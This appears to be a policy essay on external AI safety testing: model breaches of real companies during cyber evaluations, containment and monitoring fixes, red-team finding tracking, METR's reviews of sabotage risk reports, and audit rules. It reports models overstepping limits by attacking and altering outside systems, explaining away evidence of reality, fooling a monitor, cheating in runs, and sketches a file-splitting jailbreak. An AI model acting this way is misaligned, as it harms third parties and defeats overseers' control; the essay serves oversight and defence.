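Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the three breaches, which happened in April. It started looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the three breaches that Friday and contacted Irregular and the victims the following Monday. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own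 systems would ever have caught the breaches.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from another test that Irregular had built. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and the breach went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's July search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts that the company found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR is to investigate all four incidents under an initial eight-week agreement that lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it.

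In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had explained away evidence that the internet was real.

Meta disclosed on August 5 that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company. It blamed a misconfiguration by its contractor, Irregular, according to a CNN report quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). The model also changed the other company's internal systems, according to *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann). It isn't clear how long the breach went unnoticed, or what Meta had expected Irregular to check. Meta still had to answer for the test, even though it had hired a contractor. In a letter to Meta, Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, questioned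 the company's own containment, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Irregular told Google at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google made sure the three companies knew. It also notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, and says it worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures. But it told the public only after the Wall Street Journal reported the breaches in September. Google argued disclosure wasn't necessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. This argument is weak because other developers' models had attacked real companies through the same fault, and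 outsiders couldn't tell how far the fault had spread while Google kept quiet.

Irregular's own account doesn't settle the question either. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the account gives no total number of incidents, and quotes a computer scientist who objects that it doesn't include dates or the names of those responsible for the fixes.

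UK AISI handled a similar problem faster. It had deliberately given models internet access in tests that began on July 25, and some of them went beyond the agreed scope. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026). However, UK AISI didn't tell OpenAI, whose model had taken two of the 19 unsanctioned actions, until August 3, six days later.

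### Checking the environment before the model

Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The July search found that six of 141,006 runs had reached real victims. A random 10% sample of those runs would have had only a 47% chance of including any of the six.

Checking the connection before the first run would probably have worked much better, because an open connection exists in every run, whether or not the model uses it. Watching the tests live could also have helped, because the runs that led to the four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, enough time for a person or an automatic monitor to step in.

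Such checks are easy to skip when time is short. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models. The developer and assessor should therefore inspect the environment before the new model arrives, using an older model for the trial runs, and repeat only the quick checks once it arrives.

### Who answers for what

In their list of security measures, Hurel and colleagues make developers and assessors jointly responsible for incident notification. Joint responsibility is fine in a contract, but on the day of a test it can mean that nobody acts. It is safer for one party to answer for each task and for the others to have specific supporting duties. In this suggested division, bold type marks the party that answers for the task:

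| Task | Developer | Assessor | Infrastructure supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the environment | Approves the design | Specifies what the test needs | **Builds and maintains it** |
| Check isolation before each batch of runs | Withholds the model until it sees the result | **Runs the check** | Fixes any fault |
| Tell the model what is off limits | Compares the wording with the actual set-up | **Writes the instructions** | Lists the systems in scope |
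| Watch the run | Watches requests to the model | **Watches the model's actions** | Watches network traffic |
| Stop the run | Can cut off the model | Can end the test | Can disconnect the network |
| Tell affected outsiders | **Contacts them within 24 hours** | Reports a suspected breach to the developer within an hour | Preserves the logs and warns its other clients |

Any of the three can stop a run, so no single party answers for that row.

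If the assessor also supplies the test environment, as Irregular did, the developer should do its own check that the environment is isolated. Otherwise, only the organisation that built the environment checks it. The developer can do this without seeing the assessor's secret test questions, because it only needs to find out what the machines can connect to.

The supplier's duty to warn other clients matters because one supplier may serve several developers. Irregular delayed its public account until the customers involved had made their own announcements. A supplier can still warn its other clients straight away without breaching confidentiality, since a warning such as "we found an open connection in this test" doesn't identify anyone.

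A developer with the power to stop tests could also use it to halt one that was producing embarrassing results. The assessor's report should therefore list every stop, who ordered it and why. If the developer wants to keep a test stopped for more than one working day, it should have to justify this in writing.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had been relying largely on the environment's configuration to contain its models. It had spent months strengthening its security, but that work had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones.

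Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier (a program that sorts activity into categories) to monitor its internal tests in real time. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to more strongly isolated systems.

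It then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and somebody verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model looks for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision.
- The partner confirms that the exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for one elsewhere.
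- Every prompt states the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.
- A monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and a run that goes outside the scope ends.

External testing has resumed under these rules, and Anthropic says it also follows them internally. When a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

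Anthropic wants prompts to give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than make claims, such as "You do not have internet access". This rule is sensible and easy to follow. If the connection is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the model to think that real systems are part of the exercise.

But instructions can't replace isolation. When Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when Anthropic added clearer signs that it wasn't in a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. UK AISI's agents went out of scope even though their prompt had named several systems as off limits.

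Monitors can fail too. One type Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. At least one monitor should therefore check only network traffic, which the model's explanations can't change.

The list doesn't specify who confirms that the partner has done the checks, and it sets no deadline for reporting a breach. In July, Anthropic had promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors, which could fill the first gap. OpenAI has promised to review its own arrangements with outside testers, including conditions for stopping a test and procedures for reporting incidents.

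### Rules of engagement and the control team

Companies that hire people to attack their computer systems have dealt with these problems for years. SP 800-115, a 2008 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends written rules of engagement that authorise testers to carry out specified activities without asking permission each time. The guide's template covers the scope, schedule, contacts, target systems and data handling. It also includes criteria for halting the test after an incident and a process for resuming it.

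For an AI hacking test, the central part might read:

> The model may attack only the 12 machines on the attached list. Any attempt to connect to another address ends the run automatically. Either side's duty officer may stop all runs at any hour, without giving a reason first. Testing resumes when both officers have agreed in writing on what happened and what has changed.

TIBER-EU, the European framework for controlled attacks on banks and other financial institutions, adds a control team, a small group inside the bank that manages the test's risks, stays in contact with the testers and can halt the test. The testers attack live systems, and most of the bank's other staff, including its defenders, don't know that a test is under way. If the defenders spot the attack and are about to shut down an important service, the control team can step in.

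An AI developer could use a control team of three or four people: the liaison, a senior security engineer, someone with the authority to cut off the model, and a lawyer on call. The assessor would name one person to work with them. A control team would be especially useful for testing the developer's monitoring, because the staff who respond to alerts could remain unaware of the test while the team made sure nobody mistook it for a real attack.

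The comparison with banks has limits. A bank agrees to the test and owns most of the systems at risk, while the companies that Claude and Gemini broke into had not agreed to any test. Human testers can read the rules and call someone when they are unsure, but a model may run thousands of times, including at night, and can do damage before anyone responds. The most important stops therefore have to be automatic. In TIBER-EU, test managers from a public authority also follow the test, which makes it harder for a bank to halt one for convenience, but AI testing usually has nobody in that role.

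### The liaison's daily work

Most of the work of supporting an assessment is routine. Logins fail, documents are out of date, and an assessor can't tell whether a strange answer came from the model or a filter. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison to coordinate the assessment, and note that supporting it can take time from engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers throughout.

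The liaison should keep one queue of questions that both sides can see, showing when each question arrived, who is handling it and when they answered. Reasonable response targets might be four working hours for a problem that stops the assessors from working and one working day for other questions. Requests for new access would follow the deadlines in the contract. The assessor needs to phone the duty officer about a suspected breach instead of adding it to the queue.

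Because red-teamers' work looks like an attack, the developer should tag their accounts or traffic so that security staff can recognise the resulting alerts. The tag should affect only how staff respond to an alert. If it turned off a filter or told the model that it was in a test, the results would no longer describe the system that users get. The tag could also hide an intruder who had stolen an assessor's login, so staff should treat tagged activity as a real attack if it falls outside the agreed hours or scope. In a blind test of the monitoring, only the control team should be able to see the tags.

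Both sides also need a shared list of test runs that records each run's number, environment version, instructions, times and isolation check result. The assessor can keep its secret questions in a separate file. Anthropic's July search missed a whole set of transcripts, and comparing its records with a list like this might have revealed the gap a few weeks earlier.

All of this takes more time than developers tend to expect. Suppose four assessors work eight-hour days for ten days and ask five questions a day between them. The liaison might spend six hours a day on the assessment, or 60 hours. If each question takes an engineer half an hour, that adds 25 hours. Security staff might need 30 hours for checks and alerts, and lawyers and managers another 10. The total is 125 hours, or about 23 minutes of the developer's time for each hour an assessor works. If nobody reserves this time in advance,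 it has to come from people who are busy finishing the release.

### When the liaison gets in the way

Having a single contact makes questions less likely to get lost, but everything then depends on one person. That person can slow the work down, or delay or soften anything that might embarrass the company.

Delays can grow quickly as the liaison nears capacity. Suppose the liaison can handle six questions a day on average. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and handling times, the average wait for an answer in working days is 1 / (6 − the number of questions arriving per day). Assessors wait half a day if four questions arrive per day, a full day if five arrive, and two days if the average is five and a half. A small increase in the liaison's workload can therefore leave assessors waiting for much of the week.

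The early signs that assessors rely too heavily on one liaison are a growing number of unanswered questions, answers that arrive in batches, and work that stops when the liaison is ill or in a meeting. The usual remedy is to appoint a deputy and let assessors ask engineers routine technical questions directly.

A filter is harder to spot because the average response time may look fine, so the assessors should compare response times by subject. If questions about logins take four hours and questions about failed monitors take four days, something other than workload may be causing the delay. Sensitive questions can need a lawyer or a senior engineer, but then the queue should show who has them. Other warning signs are answers in polished language that no engineer would use, a liaison who attends every interview, and engineers who first hear about a serious problem when they read the draft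 report.

Assessors can check whether the liaison is filtering answers by asking an engineer to confirm a few of them. They can also ask what question the engineer received, in case someone changed it on the way. The liaison shouldn't report to the manager responsible for the launch, and assessors should be able to take urgent findings straight to the senior executive responsible for safety. If the liaison has been filtering answers, appointing a deputy who reports to the same manager won't help.

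## Acting on what outsiders find

Outside assessors can find a serious problem that never gets fixed. They usually deliver a report and move on to the next model, while the engineers who could fix the problem are busy with the launch and work from their own list of bugs. Someone at the developer, normally the liaison, has to track each finding until an engineer has fixed the problem and someone else has checked the fix, or until a named manager has accepted the risk.

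### From report to closure

Suppose red-teamers get dangerous laboratory advice from a model by splitting a request across three uploaded files. The record of that finding might look like this:

| Step | Who is responsible | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Liaison | Day 1: finding 17, with the full transcript, model version and settings |
| Merging | One person from each side | Day 1: resembles an internal ticket about requests split across messages, but stays separate because a different filter reads files |
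| Severity | Liaison and red-teamers | Day 2: high, because a novice could repeat the attack, which works in 4% of attempts |
| Owner | Head of safeguards | Day 2: a named engineer, with a fix due on day 7 |
| Fix | The engineer | Day 6: the filter now reads all the files together |
| Retest | The red-teamers | Day 8: the original attack fails 100 times out of 100, but one of ten new versions works, so the finding stays open |
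| Second fix and retest | The engineer, then the red-teamers | Day 12: the original attack and 30 new versions all fail |
| Disclosure | Liaison | Day 13: the system card describes the flaw in general terms and names who retested the fix |

Merging reports needs care because two attacks that look alike can exploit different weaknesses. If the developer files a new attack under a closed ticket, nobody will work on it. Linking the two reports is safer than deleting one.

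The two sides also need to agree on what their severity ratings mean. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the report's main conclusion. An engineer might use the same word for a flaw that needs fixing immediately. A developer that copied METR's label into its own tracker could easily give the issue the wrong priority. The developer should record both ratings and use them to set a deadline, such as two working days for a flaw that lets a novice cause serious harm. While the two sides disagree about a rating, the developer should work to the higher one.

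Findings can also get lost because the two teams' tests have different formats. If an attack takes 40 messages and the developer's automatic tests accept only one, an engineer may check the fix using the last message alone. The model may then refuse and pass the test even though the full attack still works. Assessors should supply a version of the attack that the developer can run from start to finish, and the developer should add it to the tests it repeats on every new version of the model.

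A single record that both sides can read and edit would prevent most of these losses. The developer can still keep its own tracker, which will contain secrets. Each external finding then needs an internal ticket number, and somebody has to compare the two lists every week and look for findings without an owner.

Someone other than the engineer who wrote the fix should do the retest, because that engineer will tend to check only the case they had in mind. The retest also needs enough attempts to catch an attack that rarely works. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 4% of the time will fail 50 times in a row about 13% of the time, even if nobody has fixed anything. Getting that chance below 5% takes 74 attempts.

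A closed entry should state who confirmed the fix. OpenAI's repairs after the test of its internal monitoring, for example, would count as "fixed, not independently checked". If the developer decides not to fix something, the entry should name the manager who accepted the risk and give the date when they will reconsider it.

### OpenAI's repairs in 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects in which government institutes attacked its products and it repaired them.

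In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two new flaws but at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from using them. It then analyzed them further, combined them with a different type of attack, and got past the protections about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

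Someone who reviewed each flaw separately might have rated both harmless and closed them. Developers should keep low-rated findings open to later review and occasionally check whether an attacker could combine several of them.

In a longer project from May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The two teams met roughly once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and UK AISI tested them again.

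In response to the reports, OpenAI's engineers changed the product, corrected how it enforced the company's policies, and trained some of its classifiers further. OpenAI also used a set of jailbreaks found by UK AISI to measure and improve its monitoring. Testing the whole product was especially useful because UK AISI found settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering any check, which tests of the model's answers alone would probably have missed.

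OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to develop an attack that worked on any dangerous request, and it set off many alerts while doing so.

OpenAI's account leaves it unclear how complete the repairs were. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports were still open at the end, how severe they were, or how long UK AISI's findings took to fix. The one-day repair applies only to CAISI's findings, and OpenAI doesn't mention a retest. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, credits the work with concrete security improvements, but both NIST and UK AISI refer readers to the companies' posts for details.

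### When two teams report different success rates

OpenAI switched off its account bans for UK AISI and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. This made the testing more efficient, but criminals don't get the same help, so their success rate with the same attack would be different. Differences in test conditions can also distort comparisons between models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counted five test runs in which Claude Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did, but METR warned that it had used different infrastructure and checks for cheating for the two models.

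Suppose a developer reports that a jailbreak works 2% of the time, and outsiders report 45%. The developer's team tried 400 dangerous requests once each. The outsiders tried 100 requests ten times each, and counted a request as a success if any of the ten attempts worked. Before deciding that one team is wrong, they should remove the differences between their tests one at a time:

| What the teams compare | Developer | Outsiders |
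|---|---|---|
| Results as first reported | 2% (8 of 400) | 45% (45 of 100) |
| First attempts only | 2% (8 of 400) | 14% (14 of 100) |
| First attempts with the same scoring | 3% (12 of 400) | 9% (9 of 100) |
| The same, with both on the current model | 3% (12 of 400) | 6% (6 of 100) |
| The same, with more requests from the outsiders | 3% (12 of 400) | 7% (28 of 400) |

The number of attempts explains most of the gap, and the teams can check this from the outsiders' logs without running anything new.

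The scoring differs because the outsiders counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, while the developer counted only answers that would help someone cause harm. A reviewer who doesn't know which team produced each answer rescores them all under the developer's rule. Five of the outsiders' successes are harmless generalities, but the reviewer also finds four dangerous answers that the developer's automatic grader missed.

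The outsiders had also tested the previous week's checkpoint, which lacked the latest filter. They rerun their requests on the current model, and six work. The gap is now 3 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.5, so it could be due to chance.

The remaining possible explanation is the difference in requests. The developer took its 400 from a fixed set that engineers had used while improving the filter, while the outsiders wrote their own. The outsiders write 400 more, and 28 work. The gap is now 4 points with a standard error of about 1.5, so it is probably not due to chance.

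The two teams agree on how the model handled both sets of requests. The developer's set was too easy, and the developer should now record that about 7% of new requests succeed at the first attempt. The outsiders' 45% may be close to the rate for a persistent attacker. If ten attempts each had an independent 7% chance, at least one would succeed about 52% of the time. In practice some requests are much harder than others, so the outsiders should repeat the ten-attempt test on the current model, including one run with account bans switched on.

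If the two teams ran the same requests on the same version with the same scoring and still got different rates, they would have a real disagreement. Watching each other run the test would probably be the quickest way to resolve it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

When an assessor finds a weak step in a developer's safety argument, the developer can supply more evidence, rewrite the argument or give up the claim. The assessor then has to judge whether that is enough, because there is no attack to rerun. METR has done this with several of Anthropic's risk reports.

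The first report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and its evidence that Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability.

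In one answer, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

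Anthropic published METR's review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) alongside its own internal review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic dealt with many of these, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Opus 4 might be able to hide simple reasoning about bad goals and might recognise tests without writing that it had.

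For the report on Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR first reviewed the February 11, 2026 version. After Anthropic revised it by March 3, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. One of the significant issues was METR's objection that Anthropic traced dangerous goals mainly to reinforcement learning, although they could also come from other stages of training.

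After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce such goals. METR remained "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could hide them from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognise the tests.

Some of Anthropic's answers changed METR's ratings without appearing in the public report. For instance, METR downgraded a significant issue after Anthropic told it more about a scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking. The scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those. METR labelled the issues it had dropped or downgraded after private correspondence, so readers could see where its judgement depended on evidence they didn't have.

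METR was more critical two months later. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%.

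Five employees gave higher answers at first. After Anthropic followed up with them, four chose the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR also objected that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it automated all research.

METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR rates a claim and the reasoning for it separately, which helps because a reader who heard only that METR agreed would have missed the criticism.

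METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, and wrote a second version of its May review without that issue. It published both versions and recommends reading the original, as it did for the two versions in March. That is good advice, because the second May version reviewed changes that Anthropic hadn't yet made. The miscount should stay marked as open in a shared record until the corrected report appears.

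By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Reading It For The Cybers*, published as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed the report's section on this risk in October. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who went further and wrote that, in her reading, the models had already crossed a threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

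### Management responses and follow-up audits

Auditors have a routine for findings that take months to resolve. Under the IIA's standards, an internal audit report must name the people responsible for dealing with each finding and give the date they plan to finish. Managers usually respond in writing, saying whether they agree and what they will do. US government auditing standards also require auditors to report the responsible officials' views and, if they think an objection is wrong, to explain why.

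METR recommended in March that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. An imaginary developer might respond to similar advice like this:

> We partly agree. We will monitor half of all sessions by June 30 and every session by September 30. Until then, we will monitor every session that can reach model weights. The head of internal security is responsible.

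Readers can later check a response like this, but not a promise to "consider the recommendation". Something similar already exists in AI. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists an October 2025 document with METR's recommendations on OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments and OpenAI's follow-up.

Internal auditors must then ask about progress, carry out follow-up assessments and update a tracking system. A manager's confirmation and a copy of the new procedure may be enough for a small finding, but the auditors test the control again if the finding is serious. If the fix is late, they must get an explanation, and the head of internal audit must decide whether the managers have accepted more risk than the company tolerates by delaying it.

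Without this kind of follow-up, a problem can return in one review after another. In October 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic develop ways to show the upper limit of what its models could do on long tasks. In March 2026, it complained that the evidence for such a limit was mainly the survey of 16 employees, and in May it rated the same survey inadequate. Anthropic may have been working on better tests throughout, and such tests become harder to build as models improve. But a follow-up audit would have kept one entry open from October 2025, with an owner and a date, and readers could have seen how much progress Anthropic had made.

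### When the two sides disagree

When the developer reviews a draft for factual errors, it can point out that the assessors tested the wrong version or miscounted survey answers, and send them the evidence. It shouldn't be able to change "significant" to "minor". The assessors should decide whether to accept each correction, and the record should keep the original wording and the reason for any change.

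Anthropic could veto publication of METR's March and May 2026 reviews. It didn't do so, and its own review before publication led METR to rephrase only one minor issue. METR says it wants to limit such reviews to redactions in future. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted better terms for a joint METR report on the risks from AI agents inside their companies. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, they could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

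If the two sides agree on the facts but reach different conclusions, they should publish both. On the day METR published its November report on the speed of Anthropic's research, Sam McCandlish replied on social media that many of its conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy, as ETV Bharat reports. A public reply is useful, but readers of METR's report may never see it, so it would be better to print the developer's response in the same document. Assessors should also report disagreements among themselves. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions that METR's team had some.

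Publishing both views doesn't settle what the developer should do about a dangerous flaw today. For that, the two sides need a short route to someone with the authority to decide:

1. The liaison and the assessor have one working day to agree.
2. The senior executive responsible for safety then hears both sides and gives a written decision within two working days.
3. If the assessor still believes that the risk exceeds the developer's own limits, they can take it to the board, which must respond before the release.

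The last step follows the IIA's rule for internal auditors. If managers have accepted a risk that seems greater than the company tolerates, the head of internal audit must discuss it with senior management and, if that doesn't resolve the matter, tell the board. The head of internal audit isn't responsible for resolving the risk, and an outside assessor shouldn't be either.

Only serious disputes should reach the board, such as those over a high-severity finding, a long-overdue fix, or pressure on the assessor to change a conclusion. Boards meet too rarely to handle much more, and even for these disputes, the developer should name a director whom the assessor can reach between meetings. If people could get hurt while a dispute is being resolved, the developer should switch off the affected feature before arguing about the rating.

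Suppose the executive wants to release the model while the attack with three files still works 4% of the time. The board could delay the release, turn off file uploads until the red-teamers have retested the fix, or accept the risk. If it accepts the risk, it should record its reasons, and the system card should list the finding as open.

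## Coordinating several assessors and required audits

Even after a developer has fixed a problem and someone has retested it, other outside assessors may ask about the same safeguard. A specialist evaluator might want the monitoring logs to find out whether the monitor catches misbehaving agents, a government institute to judge how dangerous the agents are, and a compliance auditor to check whether staff followed company policy. If each arrives separately, the developer has to negotiate three contracts, set up three groups of logins and have its engineers explain the same files three times.

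Developers can expect more requests for outside assessment. In May 2026, the US government announced agreements to test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (The Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*, 2026). An executive order of June 2 created a voluntary federal review of the most advanced models (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

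### Few assessors for many developers

According to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. A lot depends on METR, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 2026. No public total of assessors' staff or funding seems to exist. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend at least $200 million a year on building capacity, well above METR's $71 million in new commitments, but new evaluators will need time to learn the work.

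A rough calculation suggests that timing is as much of a problem as the total amount of work. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and each model needs two outside testers for 20 business days in each of four risk areas. That comes to 3,200 person-days a year, or about 15 full-time people. But if three developers release models in the same month, 24 testers are needed at once, including six for biology. If three outside bodies each insist on running all the tests themselves, the number rises to 72. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice, which is too short to hire anyone for a busy month.

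### What the rules require

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice make the most specific promises about testing. Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's text requires them to have qualified independent outsiders test the model for each serious risk during a full risk assessment, in addition to running their own tests. These risks always include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

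The developer can skip the outside tests if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code gives the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days. Assessors are scarce, so a developer could search in good faith and find none. A reluctant developer could also offer poor terms so that no evaluator accepts, though that would break its commitment to give evaluators adequate access, information and time.

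Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed on July 6, 2026, will instead require an independent audit of the company every year. This requirement goes further than similar laws in California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It takes effect on January 1, 2028 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. Auditors can see unredacted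 documents, but the developer may require them to read these on site and limit the notes they take. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The weakness is that the developer writes its own framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily. For example, the law requires the developer to describe how it uses outside testers but sets no minimum amount of testing by them.

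California has made rules for AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Developers may still want an audit, because a court can consider it if somebody sues over harm from a model, though it doesn't settle the case. A second law, AB 1405, passed the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports.

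The White House Accord of September 29 is also voluntary, and is one page long according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an independent outsider assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of each company's board receives the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four clauses, which set no dates and don't mention publication. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies have no common auditor or testing method, but promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

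### One test, several conclusions

Much of the evidence for these regimes could come from the same engagement. Suppose an assessor plants 200 harmful actions among the actions of a developer's internal agents, and the monitor flags 170 of them. The developer has committed in its framework to have staff review every flag within a day, and they review 150 of the 170 in that time.

| Regime | Question | What this test contributes | What is still missing |
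|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | How serious is the risk, and do the safeguards reduce it enough? | The monitor misses 15% of harmful actions | Tests of the model, and of every other serious risk |
| Illinois | Has the developer done what its framework promises? | Staff reviewed 20 flags late, which may be a material deviation | A check of the rest of the framework and the internal controls |
| White House Accord | Do the controls work as intended? | They do if the company aimed to catch 80% of harmful actions, but not if it aimed for 90% | Tests of other controls, and a report to the board committee |
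| California | Is the assessor competent and independent? | An example of the assessor's methods for its application | The state's criteria |

The test costs the same whether one body uses it or four, but each body has to reach its own conclusion. If staff had reviewed all 170 flags on time, the Illinois auditor would have had nothing to report from this test, even though the monitor would still have missed 30 harmful actions. Some tests are also useful to only some of the bodies. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Tests of whether a model can manipulate voters would therefore help with the EU code but probably not with the Illinois audit.

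Developers have to plan for reusing an assessment before the first test. Under the code, they may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission. The contract should therefore state which other assessors and authorities may see the test record. The assessor should also meet the strictest independence rule that applies. Illinois, for instance, bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other.

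State laws allow some reuse of compliance work. California's agency must, where practicable, accept reports that auditors have already prepared for similar requirements, but only for its own designation process. Illinois will let developers comply by following equivalent federal rules if those rules cover incident reporting and independent audits. The Accord wouldn't qualify, because its four clauses don't mention incident reporting.

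### METR's exercise with four developers

A single assessor can also ask several developers the same questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered February 16 to March 16. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission.

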